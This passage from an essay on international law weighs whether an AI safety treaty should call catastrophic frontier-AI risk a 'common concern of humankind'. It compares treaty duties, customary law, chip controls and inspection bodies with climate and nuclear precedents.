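If A and B had signed a text calling the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier AI a common concern, A could no longer easily dismiss B's questions as interference. B could raise the matter at any conference the text created, and other governments could support B without claiming to be in special danger.

A could still refuse to answer. The recital would not specify how carefully a state must supervise its companies, so A would have broken no promise. The International Law Commission wrote that the phrase "common concern of humankind" in its atmosphere guidelines creates no rights or obligations "as such", and the same would be true in an AI preamble. In court, B could probably do no more than use the recital to support a stricter reading of A's general duty of care.

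#### With treaty duties

If A had accepted a duty like the one Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, B could say that A is allowing an unacceptable risk within its control, and that a review by the company's own board does not meet the common licensing standards. B could also demand the test results under the duty to cooperate with verification. If the system belonged in the highest risk tier, B could demand that A stop the training.

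If A owes the duty to all the other parties (*erga omnes partes*), any of them, including B, could object to a breach without waiting for an attack. The remedy would depend on the treaty's dispute clause. Under a clause copied from the climate convention, B could force A into conciliation but not into court.

B would lose very little if negotiators deleted the recital and kept the duties, since the duty is already about *global* public safety. The recital might help a court decide that A owes the duty to every party. But the International Court of Justice has let uninjured states bring cases under the conventions against torture and genocide, and neither convention has a common concern recital. Negotiators who want B to have the right to bring a case without being injured can grant it in one sentence of an article.

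The duties would bind only states that join the treaty, and those states could later leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The remaining parties would then have some time to respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. Finke expects governments to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless they gain the technical means to switch off one another's AI development.

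### Why a treaty would work better than custom

The International Court of Justice held in its 2025 climate opinion that states owe their customary climate duties to all other states. This reasoning does not extend well to AI, so it is a weak basis for binding A without its signature. In paragraph 440, the Court relied on a common interest in global environmental commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. The system in the example runs on a company's chips in a building in country A. It could reach B's power grid over the internet, but the grid belongs to B and the networks have owners too. However large the damage, one country's company would be harming another country's property rather than a global commons.

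A duty can be owed to everyone even if it doesn't protect a shared commons such as the air or oceans. The ban on genocide, for example, is an obligation *erga omnes*. A future court could decide that preventing an AI catastrophe matters to all states in the same way, but it would first need evidence that states generally accept a legal duty to prevent one, and their practice is still sparse and contradictory. In a treaty, the parties can simply agree that each owes the duty to all the others.

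### The case for using the phrase

Frontier AI is more like coal than the deep seabed, because companies develop it inside states' borders and it can harm people far away. Common concern suits such a problem because it applies to conduct within a state's own borders. It also gives countries without AI companies a recognised interest in what happens in countries that have them. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China would sign an agreement to limit AI, and stresses that the important risks fall on all of humanity, not only on the states developing it.

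Calling AI a common concern also would not affect ownership, which matters more for AI than for most subjects. Common heritage would suggest that everyone should have a share in the most capable systems, but wider access increases the danger if a system can help someone make a biological weapon. If a recital named catastrophic risk as a common concern, governments could supervise such a system without first deciding who is entitled to use it.

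Another argument for a common concern clause is that governments may need agreed wording quickly. According to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Ministers with a week to respond to a disaster will not want to spend it debating whether AI is a commons. The clause would help because nearly all governments have already accepted such wording in another field, although a detailed text would help more.

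### Objections

Few countries build frontier AI, so calling its risks everyone's concern may seem misleading. Finke puts the American lead over China, the next country, at about seven months. A treaty could address this concern by giving nearly all the duties to states that host frontier developers or large data centres, and very light ones to the rest. The climate convention already differentiates between states in this way, although its negotiators had to deal with many more polluters.

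But if so few countries matter, the United States and China could perhaps make a deal on their own. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also start with these two countries in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both, without wider enforcement, would last until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. So the two countries could begin alone, but they would soon need others to join. A clause recognising the other countries' interest would make the invitation more polite but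 would do little else.

Benefits and military uses are a deeper source of disagreement. Developing countries care at least as much about access to AI as about preventing catastrophe. A framework convention could leave access to a separate protocol, but those countries may remember how long protocols take and insist on agreeing the access terms at the same time as the convention.

Military AI may be the most serious problem for a common concern clause. Armed forces have strong reasons to build the systems that a risk recital would describe, and to keep them secret. Treaties usually avoid this problem by exempting military activities. The preamble to the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention calls for a "globally applicable legal framework", but Villalobos and Maas point out that the convention makes exceptions for national security and defence. If an AI safety treaty did the same, state A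 could move the dangerous project into a defence ministry and state B would lose its claim.

Governments are trying to deal with autonomous weapons, one part of military AI, separately. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin in November* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials wanted talks on a binding instrument to start at a weapons conference that month. A ban on certain weapons would be welcome, but it might not cover a military system that is dangerous because people may lose control of it.

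#### Chip controls in the name of humanity

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and a common concern clause could make such restrictions look like concern for everyone's safety when their purpose is to stay ahead. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how this might read. It would bar countries that do not join from owning or operating AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, for "the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, so a country outside the treaty would see the two leading AI powers withholding chips from it in humanity's name.

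Druzin and colleagues mention that critics similarly suspect precaution may be a cover for protectionism. People have made the same complaint about the EU's carbon border charge.

One reply is that governments already restrict chips on national security grounds and do not need the language of common concern to do so. Another is that a treaty could limit the practice, much as WTO rules limited the American shrimp ban. It could require the restricting state to treat equal risks equally, give reasons and allow an appeal, and it could promise chips to any country that accepts inspection. Scher and colleagues propose supervised access for countries that join. This second reply is fairly good in principle, but in practice it depends on who decides that a country is safe enough. In their proposal, each council member could veto decisions of the technical body that does the checking.

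### What an inspecting body would add

A common concern clause would not bring inspections, and most treaties that contain one do not provide for them either. The climate and biodiversity conventions rely mainly on governments' own reports. Self-reporting works tolerably for emissions because outsiders can estimate a country's coal use from trade figures, but they cannot estimate what an unreleased AI system can do.

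In the example, B could demand the company's test results but could not check them. If the company withheld the worst results, B might never find out, whatever rights the treaty gave it. An inspecting body could visit the data centre, check how much computing power the company had used, and find out whether the system had the licence it needed. B would then have evidence that did not come from A, A's company or B's own spies, whom A would not believe.

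This is why most draft treaties create such a body. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, lists an international safety agency, a safety and cooperation commission, and an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. In the CIGI outline, an agency sets standards, accredits national bodies and monitors compliance, while a separate council makes the political decisions. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

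Scher and colleagues give the most detail on what inspectors would do. Inspectors would count chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies make them. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

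At their full rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need about two years to reach the level at which the draft bans training, but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval. Inspectors would therefore depend on tips and whistleblowers to detect smaller runs.

Counting chips also becomes less informative over time. Better algorithms let developers build more capable systems with the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit gradually permits more dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, which is much harder to inspect than a data center. The CIGI outline relies more on testing what a system can do, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that these methods are still at an early stage. Inspectors might learn exactly how A's company trained its system and still be unable to tell B whether the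 system was safe.

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear facilities. Finke attributes this to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger and assumes that governments willing to negotiate over AI would take its risks as seriously.

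The preamble of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war". Scher and colleagues modeled their own preamble on it, beginning with alarm at the prospect of all people dying. Both preambles describe a danger to everyone without calling it a common concern. For an AI treaty with inspectors, the nuclear treaty is at least as useful a precedent as the climate convention, because one of its articles requires states to let inspectors in.
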